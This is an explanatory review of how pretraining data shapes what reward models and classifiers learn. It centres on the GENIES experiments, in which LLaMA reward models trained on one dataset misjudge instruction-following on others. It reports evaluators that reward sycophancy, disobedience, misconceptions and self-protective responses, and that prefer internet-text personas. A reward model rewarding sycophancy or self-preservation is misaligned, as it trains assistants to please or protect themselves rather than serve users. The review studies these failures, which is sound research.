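# How pretraining data shapes what reward models and fine-tuned classifiers learn to reward

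## Evaluators built from language models, and what their labels leave open

An evaluator is a model that scores, ranks or labels text. AI developers use evaluators when there is too much text for people to read, such as when filtering web pages for training data, flagging harmful messages or picking the best of several draft answers. The best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT. In this method, a reward model (one type of evaluator) grades a language model's answers, and further training makes the language model produce more answers like the ones that were graded highly.

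Most evaluators are fine-tuned language models. A developer takes a model already trained on an enormous body of text and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further on a much smaller set of examples that people have labelled. The developer wants the evaluator to judge a particular property, called the intended concept, such as whether an answer follows the instruction or whether a message is harmful. But the training data contain only texts and labels, and the labels often fit several concepts equally well.

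### From predicting words to scoring text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where "blue" or "clear" is a likely next word and "refrigerator" is not. Pretraining repeats this prediction over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is already in it.

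A pretrained language model is good at continuing documents and poor at answering people. For example, in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar for 2009. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

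A language model has to work out a good deal about a text in order to predict it, which makes the model a useful starting point for an evaluator. It turns the text into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final "unembedding" layer converts those numbers into probabilities for the next token. To make an evaluator, the developer replaces the final layer with a new one that returns a single number, a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) started the new layer from random weights. Everything beneath it comes from the base model, the language model from which the evaluator is fine-tuned.

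The base model may already have been fine-tuned before it is trained as a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-3 that they had tuned on demonstrations of good answers, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned (trained to answer requests). Model sizes range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters in the survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). The reward model's own fine-tuning is brief. Ouyang and colleagues had 33,000 prompts for theirs, and *Nemotron-Cascade* reports its best results from a single pass through the preference data.

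### Reward models, classifiers and judges

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one score. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the one people preferred. Labellers rarely produce these pairs one at a time. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, had each labeller rank four to nine responses, which yields six to 36 pairs per prompt.

A classifier assigns texts to categories, and it is trained on single texts, each labeled with a category. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used one to grade about 500 million web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They treated everything graded 3 or above as harmful, which came to 5.5% of their training text. If such a classifier learned a mistaken definition of harm, the mistake would carry over into whatever the developers did with the documents.

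Judges keep the unembedding layer and give their verdicts in words. Some are ordinary assistants with a suitable prompt, and others are fine-tuned for judging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked Google's PaLM 2 which of two responses was better. They presented the responses in both orders because models tend to favour a position, sampled eight verdicts for each order and took the majority. A judge can be given its criterion in plain language, but reward models and classifiers get theirs only through the labels, so the problem of labels leaving the criterion open is clearest in their case.

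### The loss for one pair

The usual way to train a reward model goes back to a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every item has a hidden strength $s$, a positive number, and item A beats item B with probability $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$. Writing each strength as $s = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the item's score, and dividing top and bottom by $s_A$ turns this into

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B), \qquad \text{with } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

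The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model supplies the scores $r$, and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the human choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

Suppose the prompt is "Name the largest moon of Saturn." The chosen response is "The largest moon of Saturn is Titan", and the rejected one ends with "Europa" (a moon of Jupiter) instead. If the untrained reward model gives both the same score, the difference is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If after some training it gives Titan 1.5 and Europa 0.5, the difference is 1, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. The size of the loss's slope is 1 − σ(difference), which is 0.27 for the correctly ranked pair and 0.73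 for the swapped one. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore affect the weights most, and pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the arbitrary constant added to the scores can differ for every prompt. This is mostly harmless, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores never changes which response ranks first. The labels also leave open something that does change the ranking.

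### One label, several concepts

"Titan" follows the instruction, is true, and is what a knowledgeable author would write. It is also very probably the more predictable text, since "largest moon of Saturn" appears near "Titan" far more often than near "Europa". The label is the same whichever of these four qualities made "Titan" the better answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general defect, which is that a preference label records which response won but not which qualities decided the matter or how much each weighed.

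More data of the same kind does not help. Suppose that in a training set of any size, every chosen response is true and follows the instruction, while every rejected response is false and doesn't follow it. One reward model gives 4 points to responses that follow the instruction and 0 to the rest, and another gives 4 points to true responses and 0 to the rest. Both models score the chosen response 4 points higher on every pair, so both have a loss of −log σ(4), or about 0.018. Their losses would also be equal with any other number in place of 4, and both approach zero as that number grows. Minimising the loss therefore does not favour either model.

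Data of this kind are underspecified, meaning that two or more concepts give the same labels on every example. Distinguishing the concepts requires a disambiguating example, which they would label differently. If "Give a wrong answer on purpose" is added to the prompt, the response with Europa becomes the one that follows the instruction. The first reward model again has a loss of 0.018 on this pair, while the truth-scoring model has a loss of 4.018. One such example among a thousand pairs raises the truth-scoring model's average loss from 0.018 to about 0.022, a small penalty where there was none before. Separating truth from predictability requires a different example, perhaps a question where a popular misconception appears in print more often than the correct answer.

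The term underspecification comes from a broader diagnosis by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They compare this to a system with more unknowns than equations, and distinguish it from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong rule fits the training data better than the right one. Their example of the familiar failure is a skin-cancer detector that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so a detector that ignored them would have scored worse. In the underspecified case, the intended concept fits as well as any rival, so a developer could have it without losing accuracy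 if there were some way to specify it.

A routine test will not reveal the problem, because test pairs from the same source contain the same coincidences. The problem is even harder to see in real preference data, where labellers often disagree. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on their choices predicted those choices with 72.4% accuracy. If a rival concept led to a different label than the intended one on one pair in a hundred, the accuracy could change by at most one percentage point, and few developers would take that as a sign of a problem.

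### Perplexity, persona and register

Three of the terms needed to describe the rival concepts come from the study of language and language models.

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token after reading everything before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens. Treat each word of the Saturn answer as one token, and suppose a model gives each of the first six words a probability of 0.5, then 0.8 to "Titan" and 0.01 to "Europa". The Titan sentence has a perplexity of 1.87 and the Europa sentence 3.50. The figures belong to the model as much as to the sentence, and another model would give others.

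A rule that always picks the response with the lower perplexity would get this pair right without any fine-tuning. Clymer and colleagues compare against this rule, which they call the "zero-shot policy"; a plainer name is likelihood baseline. They score each response by the average log probability of its tokens given the prompt, which produces the same ranking.

A persona is a model's representation of a kind of author or speaker. Minder and colleagues define it as the set of hidden characteristics (traits, values, style) that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends is still one persona if their values stay the same. The philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026) similarly describes stable profiles with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Language models plausibly form such representations because they help predict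 text. If the first paragraph of a page reads like the work of a careful astronomer, the next is easier to predict, including its spelling and whether the writer admits doubt. Minder and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis about pretraining. This matters for evaluators because a persona's traits come bundled. A reward model that scored answers by how much they resemble the astronomer's would reward the astronomer's tone as well as accuracy.

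A register is a variety of language tied to a situation or source, such as news prose or forum talk. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses a large web crawl that an earlier fine-tuned classifier had sorted by register. The English part held about 695 billion tokens from wikis and information sites, 404 billion of news, 314 billion from discussion forums and 20 billion of song lyrics and poems. A model pretrained on such a crawl is trained on about 35 times as much encyclopedic prose as verse. Register is distinct from persona, since one person writes in several registers and many sorts of people post on the same forum. But the two can easily coincide in a small labelled dataset, for instance if all the good answers read like an encyclopedia and all the bad ones like a quarrel.

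### What breaks the tie

Fine-tuning returns one particular evaluator, so something other than the labels must determine which one. Eisenstein and colleagues ran an experiment that narrows down what that is. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again varying the seed, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out data. At the largest size, three billion parameters, their accuracy on a dialogue task averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

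However, when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored 16 new candidate responses to a prompt, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time, on both the dialogue task and a summarisation task. Models from the same pretraining run scored each other's top choices higher than models from different runs did, and this gap remained in the larger models.

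The labels were the same throughout, so differences in pretraining must account for part of the disagreement, but they do not account for all of it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten scoring layers on one shared Gemma model, trained on the same preference data, still gave identical responses rewards that differed by more than a constant shift. Experiments with random seeds also cannot reveal which concept any of these reward models had adopted, because changing the seed does not alter pretraining in any identifiable direction.

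We do not yet know what determines which of the concepts that fit the labels becomes the default concept, the one a fine-tuned evaluator adopts. Clymer and colleagues found that reward models tend to favour personas that resemble internet text over instruction-following, which suggests that the default depends on the content of the pretraining data and not only on chance details of pretraining. Another possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to fit data with the rule that is simplest for them. The two explanations may overlap, because which rules are simple for a pretrained network depends on its pretraining data.

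## Reward models that favour internet-text personas: the GENIES experiments

Clymer and colleagues arrived at their claim about personas while studying whether developers could train a reward model only on instructions where people can judge the responses, and still trust it on the rest. People can judge whether a grocery list makes a healthy meal, for example, but they may be unable to judge a research plan from a system that knows more than they do. Nobody can test the reward model directly on these harder cases, because the test would need labels that people cannot supply. Clymer and colleagues therefore ran an analogous test, in which they trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another kind where people can still judge the responses.

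The same experiments provide evidence about which concept a reward model learns when its training labels fit several. A model that has learned to judge instruction-following should do so accurately for nearly any instruction it understands, while one that has learned another concept that fits the labels should fail when the two concepts favour different responses.

### The 69 distribution shifts

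In each test, a reward model is trained on a source dataset and tested on a target dataset of a different kind, a change known as a distribution shift. Every example pairs a good response to an instruction with a worse one, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. Clymer and colleagues define instruction-following as reliably avoiding egregious violations of an instruction, on any commonsense reading of it. Most of their pairs therefore contrast a clearly acceptable response with a clearly bad one, so doubtful labels are unlikely to explain a model's failures.

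The 69 shifts fall into eight categories. Six of these are "extreme" shifts, where source and target look very different but the target does not aim at any particular mistake:

- Skill: from Python problems to US history, or from cooking to Raven matrices (puzzles about completing a pattern).
- Difficulty: from easy instructions to hard ones, where "hard" means that fewer English speakers could judge the answers.
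- Quality: from pairs of poor responses to pairs of better ones. In the low-quality code set, for example, the preferred program has one bug and the other has at least four.
- Similarity to pretraining data: from ordinary instructions to kinds that rarely occur online, such as problems in a version of Python with altered syntax.
- Encoding: from plain English to Spanish, or to text with commas between the words.
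- Context: from answering history questions to writing a fictional character who knows history.

The other two categories contain "probing" shifts, which test specific guesses about how a reward model might go wrong. In most of the "unwanted personas" shifts, the worse response reflects a familiar human error or motive. In the "spurious cues" shifts, the worse response has a feature that accompanied good responses in the source dataset. In one shift, for example, the preferred response is always the shorter one in the source and always the longer one in the target. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the probing shifts could fit either category.

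Nearly all the persona shifts share one source dataset, a mix of general-purpose instructions from Alpaca and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. In this data, the response that follows the instruction is usually also correct, helpful and what a sensible person would write, so a reward model trained on it could learn to reward any of these qualities. The probing targets consist of examples that distinguish between them.

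### How the datasets were made and checked

The shifts draw on 68 datasets, 11 of them taken unchanged from existing collections. ChatGPT wrote another 24 from scratch, and GPT-4 filtered the results. The remaining 33 mix existing and generated text, and in most of these ChatGPT wrote only the worse responses. For the extreme shifts, Clymer and colleagues asked ChatGPT for bad responses that would be hard to recognise as bad.

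An undergraduate then judged samples from seven datasets and agreed with the labels on 154 of 164 examples. Nine of the ten disagreements came from one dataset, where the task is to pick which of two comments on the forum r/ChangeMyView received more upvotes. The undergraduate also marked three of 21 coding examples as faulty, and in at least one of them, comments in the program revealed where the bugs were. These are good results for machine-written data, but none of the seven datasets was the target of a probing shift, and the study's main conclusion depends on those targets.

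The main reward model started from LLaMA-30B, a Meta model with about 30 billion parameters that was pretrained but not instruction-tuned. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Each source dataset had about 650 examples, and training ran for 100 steps of 32 examples, or roughly five passes through the data. The models usually stopped improving within 50 steps. The researchers stored the weights at reduced precision, which they think lowered accuracy by about 5%.

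### Elicitation and differential elicitation

A low score on Spanish instructions might mean that the reward model learned the wrong concept, or only that its base model knows little Spanish. To separate the two, Clymer and colleagues compare three accuracies on the same target:

- $S$ is the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on the source dataset.
- $T$ is the accuracy after fine-tuning on up to 650 examples of the target itself, using whichever of several tuning methods does best. It serves as an estimate of what the model is capable of.
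- $Z$ is the accuracy of the likelihood baseline, which involves no fine-tuning.

From these they compute

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S-Z}{T}.$$

Elicitation is the share of examples a model gets right, out of those it is capable of getting right. Differential elicitation is how much fine-tuning raises that share above the likelihood baseline.

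One reward model was trained on Python problems and tested on science questions that ask for a wrong answer. Its accuracy $S$ was 42.4%, with $T$ at 95.2% and $Z$ at 18.4%. Its elicitation was therefore 42.4/95.2, or 45%, and its differential elicitation was (42.4 − 18.4)/95.2, or 25%. Random guessing would score higher on both measures, at 53% and 33%. A reward model can improve a good deal on the baseline and still choose against the instruction more often than not.

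### Strong results on unfamiliar subjects

Models generalized well across the extreme shifts, with elicitation averaging about 85%. LLaMA-30B trained on Python problems judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy (90% according to an appendix), an elicitation of 87%. Training on normal Python gave 96% elicitation on Python with altered syntax, and training on easy Raven matrices gave 75% on much harder ones.

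These results alone don't show that fine-tuning brought out a general concept of instruction-following, because the extreme shifts rarely separate instruction-following from other qualities of good answers. Good code and good history answers both do what the user asked, but they are also correct, competent and typical of what a knowledgeable person would write.

On the probing shifts, which do separate them, elicitation averaged about 53%, close to chance. Even reward models that had done well on the extreme shifts did badly on these. The Python-trained model that scored at least 84% on US history got 59% on common misconceptions and 42% on requests for wrong answers.

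### The probing sets one by one

The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA-30B reward models on particular probing targets. The paper reports the accuracies in the last eight rows. For the first four rows it reports only the differential elicitation, and the accuracy follows from $S = Z + \text{differential elicitation} \times T$, to within about half a point.

| Source dataset | Probing target | Accuracy ($S$) | Likelihood baseline ($Z$) | After training on target ($T$) |
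|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions and exams | Requests for wrong answers | 10% | 18% | 95% |
| General instructions and exams | Common misconceptions | 64% | 41% | 94% |
| General instructions and exams | Rewards for disobeying | 50% | 48% | 92% |
| General instructions and exams | Sycophancy (mimicry) | 42% | 52% | 97% |
| Python | Requests for wrong answers | 42% | 18% | 95% |
| Python | Common misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 94% |
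| Raven matrices | Cognitive reflection | 13% | 37% | 100% |
| Raven matrices | Sycophancy (mimicry) | 94% | 52% | 97% |
| Maths | Rewards for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| Maths | Personality traits | 65% | 87% | 100% |
| US history | Avoiding punishment | 53% | 53% | 100% |
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 12% | 14% | 100% |

**Requests for wrong answers.** This set takes science questions from the ARC benchmark and asks for an incorrect answer. After training on general instructions and exams, the reward model ignored the instruction and scored the correct answer higher about nine times in ten. The likelihood baseline did slightly better, so fine-tuning had moved the model further from the intended concept. The model may favour what an earnest, knowledgeable author would write, since such a person would answer a science question correctly. It may instead use a simpler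 cue, whether the answer is true, which fits nearly every exam question in the training data. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, but in either case the model isn't rewarding instruction-following.

**Common misconceptions.** The TruthfulQA benchmark asks questions that many people answer wrongly, and following the instruction here means giving the true answer. A reward model that had learned to score truth should do well. LLaMA-30B scored 94% when trained on TruthfulQA itself, but 64% when trained on general instructions. This gap could arise if the model favoured the persona of an ordinary person who believes what most people believe, using how often a claim appears in print as its cue. Training on general instructions still raised the score by 23 points from the likelihood baseline of 41%.

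**Cognitive reflection tests** are short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After training on Raven matrices, the reward model picked the correct answer only 13% of the time in one of the three sets. Hasty human reasoning would produce that result, but the probabilities the base model assigns to the answers can't fully explain it, because the likelihood baseline reached 37%. Training on the matrices may have taught the model to reward answers that continue a visible pattern, and "10 cents" comes from simply subtracting 100 from 110.

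One instruction in this set asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids an answer in capital letters, but also offers 100 dollars for one. The suggested persona is a self-interested human who takes the money. Clymer and colleagues write that the reward model preferred blatantly disobedient responses, but its accuracy was about 50%. A model that consistently scored responses as a greedy person would should have had a much lower accuracy. The result fits better with a model that is indifferent between the two responses. If both name a dog, a reward model that judges only whether the answer is sensible has no reason to prefer either.

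**Survival and punishment.** Two sets test for self-protective motives, which we would expect in a person or a fictional AI but not in a neutral judge of instructions. On the survival set, the model trained on general instructions scored a little over 60%, somewhat better than chance. On the punishment set, a model trained on US history scored 53%, the same as the likelihood baseline. These results show that the models did not reliably judge instruction-following, but not that they consistently preferred self-preservation.

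Four sets built on earlier tests from Anthropic look for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The persona here is an agreeable person who avoids contradicting anyone. In one of the sets, called mimicry, the sycophantic response repeats a user's mistake. On this set, training on general instructions from Alpaca gave 42% accuracy, somewhat worse than guessing, while training on Raven matrices gave 94%, close to the ceiling of 97%. One possible reason is that Alpaca contains many friendly, accommodating answers, so agreeableness fits its labels, while the puzzles contain no conversation.

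A cue in the training data itself can cause a much clearer failure than any of these. When the preferred response was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test, accuracy fell almost to zero. The rule "shorter is better" fitted every training label, so no persona is needed to explain the result.

### Larger models improved only on the extreme shifts

Clymer and colleagues repeated the experiments with three smaller models: LLaMA-13B, LLaMA-7B and OpenLLaMA-3B. On the extreme shifts, accuracy rose with model size, and faster than the likelihood baseline's did. On the probing shifts, larger models were no more accurate on average. One would expect this if larger models are better at recognising correct and competent answers but no better at identifying which concept the developers intended when several fit the labels.

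The models also tended to fail on the same shifts. Across all 69 shifts, LLaMA-30B's accuracy correlated at 0.95 with the 13B model's, 0.90 with the 7B model's and 0.74 with OpenLLaMA-3B's. A developer could therefore find many of a large reward model's weak spots by testing a small one. The lower correlation for OpenLLaMA-3B could be due to its smaller size, the different pretraining text used by the separate project that reproduced LLaMA, or the different learning rate the researchers used to train it. The largest model is only ten times the size of the smallest, which is a narrow range for predicting the behaviour of much larger models.

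### How far the results support the persona explanation

Clymer and colleagues observed which responses their models gave higher scores and inferred that the models favour "personas that resemble internet text". They did not measure a persona inside any of the models.

The main argument for this reading is that it connects failures that otherwise look unrelated. A preference for what an ordinary person would sincerely write explains both why reward models reject a wrong answer that the user requested and why they accept misconceptions. A preference for true answers would explain only the first. This reading also explains how a model could make a mistake that its training examples never rewarded. A few hundred general instructions and exam questions are unlikely to contain many trick problems about bats and balls, so the tendency to get them wrong probably came from somewhere else.

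The Raven-trained model is hard to reconcile with this account. It made the hasty reasoner's mistake on 87% of the cognitive reflection problems, yet it almost never rewarded the sycophantic response in the mimicry set. If it had rewarded resemblance to a typical human author by default, it should have shown both behaviours, because a persona's traits occur together. Several scores near 50% also fit a model with no relevant preference at least as well as one with a human motive. The hypothesis that models use different cues in different tests may explain the data about as well as personas do, although it needs more assumptions.

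The evidence for a link to internet text is also indirect. Reward models made many of the same mistakes as the likelihood baseline, but this overlap has more than one possible explanation. The study did not test whether changing the pretraining data would change the default concept.

In much of the data, people or existing benchmarks supplied the good responses and ChatGPT supplied the bad ones, so a reward model could score well by detecting how ChatGPT writes when it answers badly on purpose. That style would carry over from Python to US history, since ChatGPT wrote bad responses for both. Detecting it would help less on many probing sets, where the bad response is an honest answer or a common misconception. This difference could explain some of the gap between 85% and 53%, and the reported experiments do not rule this out. The undergraduate's audit looked for wrong labels, ill-posed instructions,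 ambiguous answers and responses that gave the answer away, but the paper does not report any check on writing style.

The capability measure may make some failures look worse than they are, because fine-tuning on the target can teach a model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had. LLaMA-7B reached 99% on hard ordering puzzles this way, and the researchers suspect that it had built a small circuit for the task. The target may also contain a shortcut. In the sycophancy sets, certain phrases in the prompt revealed the correct answer, so the researchers estimated $T$ on versions without them. The requests for wrong answers have a similar weakness. A model trained on them can reach 95% by always scoring the false answer higher, regardless of the request. That result shows that LLaMA-30B can tell true answers from false ones, but not that it has a usable concept of doing what the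 user asked. Clymer and colleagues also note that a high $T$ does not show that a model represents instruction-following in the abstract.

Even so, the results count against the idea that the models had learned to judge instruction-following, because an accuracy of 10% on requests for wrong answers is far below chance, whatever the value of $T$. But the average of 53% doesn't show how often reward models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the probing sets to find failures.

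### Later work on newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of the 69 shifts on reward models built from newer base models. This is a serious gap because LLaMA-30B dates from early 2023, and many later reward models start from instruction-tuned models, which have already been trained on unusual requests. The closest later work either uses a different kind of model or studies a different question.

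The developer wassname reused some of the GENIES datasets in an unfinished project, *Representation Preference Optimization*. The project trained a language model on the set that asks for unhelpful answers and tested it on another set, about refusing to help with illegal requests. Accuracy was 90% on held-out examples from the first set and 22% on the second, where the model had scored 39% before training. But the project used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The reward is instead implicit in the probabilities the model gives to responses. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that implicit reward models tend to generalise worse than ones with a dedicated scoring layer, even with the same data and base model. The low score may therefore reflect the use of DPO more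 than the behaviour of the reward models in GENIES.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested newer reward models more directly, using mathematics problems. When the researchers removed the question and left only the proposed solution, scores from reward models based on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 changed little. In one experiment, a language model that answered 64.4% of problems correctly on its own reached 66.5% when a reward model picked the best of 16 attempts, and 66.1% when the reward model could not see the question. The drop should have been larger if the reward model scored solutions mainly by how well they answered the question. But a worked solution often reveals the problem, and scores shifted more when the researchers swapped in another problem or changed the original's numbers, so these reward models do use the question when it is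 there. The experiment did not test requests where a correct solution would be the wrong response.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies a related setting, in which strong models are trained on preference labels from weaker ones. These models can appear successful on data like their training data and still fail on other preference datasets. The paper presents evidence that fine-tuning makes them favour features specific to the source data. This supports the general warning about routine tests, though it suggests the problem comes from the fine-tuning data rather than a persona from pretraining.

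Requests for wrong answers have attracted the most follow-up, but in models that write answers instead of scoring them. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gave small language models ordinary tasks in two versions, one asking for the correct answer and the other for something else, such as an incorrect option, the opposite sentiment label or twice the correct number. Doing a task well and following the altered instruction did not consistently go together across tasks, and the paper recommends reporting them as separate scores. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) includes requests for deliberately incorrect answers in a benchmark of instructions that go against a model's training habits. Its explanation does not involve a persona. It suggests that such requests are rare in the data used to train assistants, so the data do little to teach a model to distinguish answering correctly from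 doing what the user asked.

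## Whether evaluators reward probable text or features common in it

Clymer and colleagues noticed in the GENIES failures that their reward models usually gave the higher score to the more probable response, and did worst on datasets where the correct response was the improbable one. Two hypotheses could explain this. The likelihood hypothesis is that a reward model scores how probable the text is, or something very close to that. The salience hypothesis is that it scores particular features, such as a helpful tone, that stand out to the model because they are common in pretraining text. Text with common features is usually probable, so the two hypotheses mostly predict the same scores.

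The likelihood and salience hypotheses can still make different predictions. Suppose a user asks for a quiet place to spend a weekend, and two equally friendly and sensible answers differ only in the town they name. One town is famous, and the other is a village whose name rarely appears online, which makes the second answer less probable. The likelihood hypothesis predicts a lower score for the village, while the salience hypothesis predicts about the same score for both. If reward models score likelihood, a developer can find their weaknesses by computing perplexities, but if they score features, the developer has to find out which features.

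### How far reward models agree with the likelihood baseline

Across the 69 distribution shifts, Clymer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between the accuracy of LLaMA-30B reward models and that of the likelihood baseline. This correlation could arise because some datasets are easier than others. They measured capability as the accuracy LLaMA-30B reached after training on the target itself, and it hardly predicted how well a model trained on the source would do on the target (r below 0.07). This is weaker evidence against the dataset-difficulty explanation than it looks, because capability was close to 100% on most targets and so varied too little to correlate strongly with anything.

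The overlap also shows up on individual pairs. The reward models agreed with the baseline slightly more often than they chose the correct, instruction-following response (70% versus 66% of target examples).

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If a reward model is right on a fraction $a$ of pairs, the baseline is right on a fraction $z$, and their errors are unrelated, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

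$$\text{chance agreement} = az + (1-a)(1-z).$$

Clymer and colleagues do not report the average $z$, but their results for random guessing imply it. Guessing has a differential elicitation of −24% on the extreme shifts and +8% on the probing shifts. Since guessing is right half the time and capability is close to 100%, the baseline must be right on about 74% of extreme pairs and 42% of probing pairs. These average 58%, which gives a chance agreement of 0.66 × 0.58 + 0.34 × 0.42, or about 53%, well below the observed 70%.

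Part of the surplus arises because the reward models and the baseline are both usually right on the extreme shifts. The reward models' accuracy was about 81% on the extreme shifts and 51% on the probing shifts, so chance agreement is 65% and 50% respectively, or 57% on average. The remaining surplus is about 13 points. Calculating chance agreement separately for each dataset would probably reduce it further but not eliminate it, because within most datasets the reward model was less accurate on the pairs that the baseline got wrong.

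### Why the scoring layer has no built-in preference

Nothing in the design of a reward model favours probable text. A language model produces probable text by construction, but a reward model replaces the layer that computes token probabilities with a randomly initialised scoring layer. Its score is $u \cdot h$, for weights $u$ and a hidden state $h$. Since $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely starting points and give opposite scores, the initial score is as likely to favour improbable text as probable text.

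The loss is also symmetric, so if the labels on every pair were swapped, weights $-u$ would have the same loss that $u$ had on the original labels. Clymer and colleagues likewise note that flipping the labels would flip the results. So although pretraining can determine which features are available in the hidden state, the labels have to determine which direction counts as good.

### Likelihood as a cue in the training data

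A reward model could learn from the labels to prefer probable responses if those responses were usually correct. There are many more ways to get an answer wrong than right, so wrong answers tend to be harder to predict. In the source datasets, the baseline chose the correct response on 78% of pairs for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing shifts. A reward model could therefore do fairly well in training by scoring responses on their likelihood, and then apply the same rule to the target data.

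Clymer and colleagues tested whether reward models learn the rule from their training data. If they do, models trained on sources where the rule works well should follow it more closely on the target. For each shift, the researchers took the target pairs that either the reward model or the baseline got wrong and calculated the share that both got wrong. The baseline's accuracy on the source data predicted this share only weakly (r = 0.2).

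Clymer and colleagues then reused many of the target datasets for training, including some where the more probable response is usually the wrong one. A model that used likelihood as a cue should learn from such data to reward improbable text, so its accuracy should be high where the baseline's is low. Instead, the correlation between the two accuracies disappeared. This counts against the cue explanation, and also against a fixed preference for probable text, which would have kept the correlation positive whatever the labels were. Clymer and colleagues do not think it rules out the cue explanation, because many of the reused datasets are narrow. In the sycophancy sets, for instance, the preferred responses all contain some of the same words, so a model could fit the labels by detecting those words without using likelihood.

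On the extreme shifts, the reward models' lead grew with model size, which would make sense if larger models relied less on likelihood. But larger models also shared more of their errors with the baseline. Higher accuracy alone would not cause this, since unrelated errors coincide less often as they become rarer. Larger models may make fewer random errors, so that a larger share of their remaining errors is systematic.

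Clymer and colleagues suggest salience as an alternative explanation but call their evidence for it weak. They did not count how often any feature appears in pretraining text, so the main argument for salience is that the cue explanation did poorly. They also found that different tuning methods beat the baseline on the same shifts, and took this as a sign that the methods use similar representations beyond perplexity. But this comparison subtracts the same baseline accuracy from every method's result, which would produce some correlation by itself.

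### Likelihood and reward in newer models

More recent studies compare scores with likelihood directly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five fine-tuned reward models on 4,800 responses to real users' prompts. They used ten language models to measure how predictable each response was. For each language model $m$, they calculated

$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \text{median of } s \text{ over the other language models},$$

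where $s$ is the response's log probability per byte of text. The subtraction removes whatever makes a response predictable to language models in general and leaves what makes it predictable to $m$ in particular, such as $m$'s own style.

For each of the five reward models, the average absolute correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and reward was about 0.1, with values of 0.2 to 0.4 for the language models with the strongest correlations. Squaring these values gives the share of variation in reward rankings associated with style, which is about 1% on average and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases. The correlations were positive for some language models and negative for others, so the reward models penalised some styles. This looks more like a response to particular features than a general preference for likelihood. But the measure leaves out general predictability, so it cannot show whether the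 reward models also favour predictable text.

Reward models also lean towards text from their own base model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes a test with 977 prompts and responses from eight language models. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. This remained true when the researchers separated the models by preference data, so the base model has an effect of its own. Both hypotheses could explain this effect, since a model assigns high probability to its own outputs, and those outputs contain many features it often produces.

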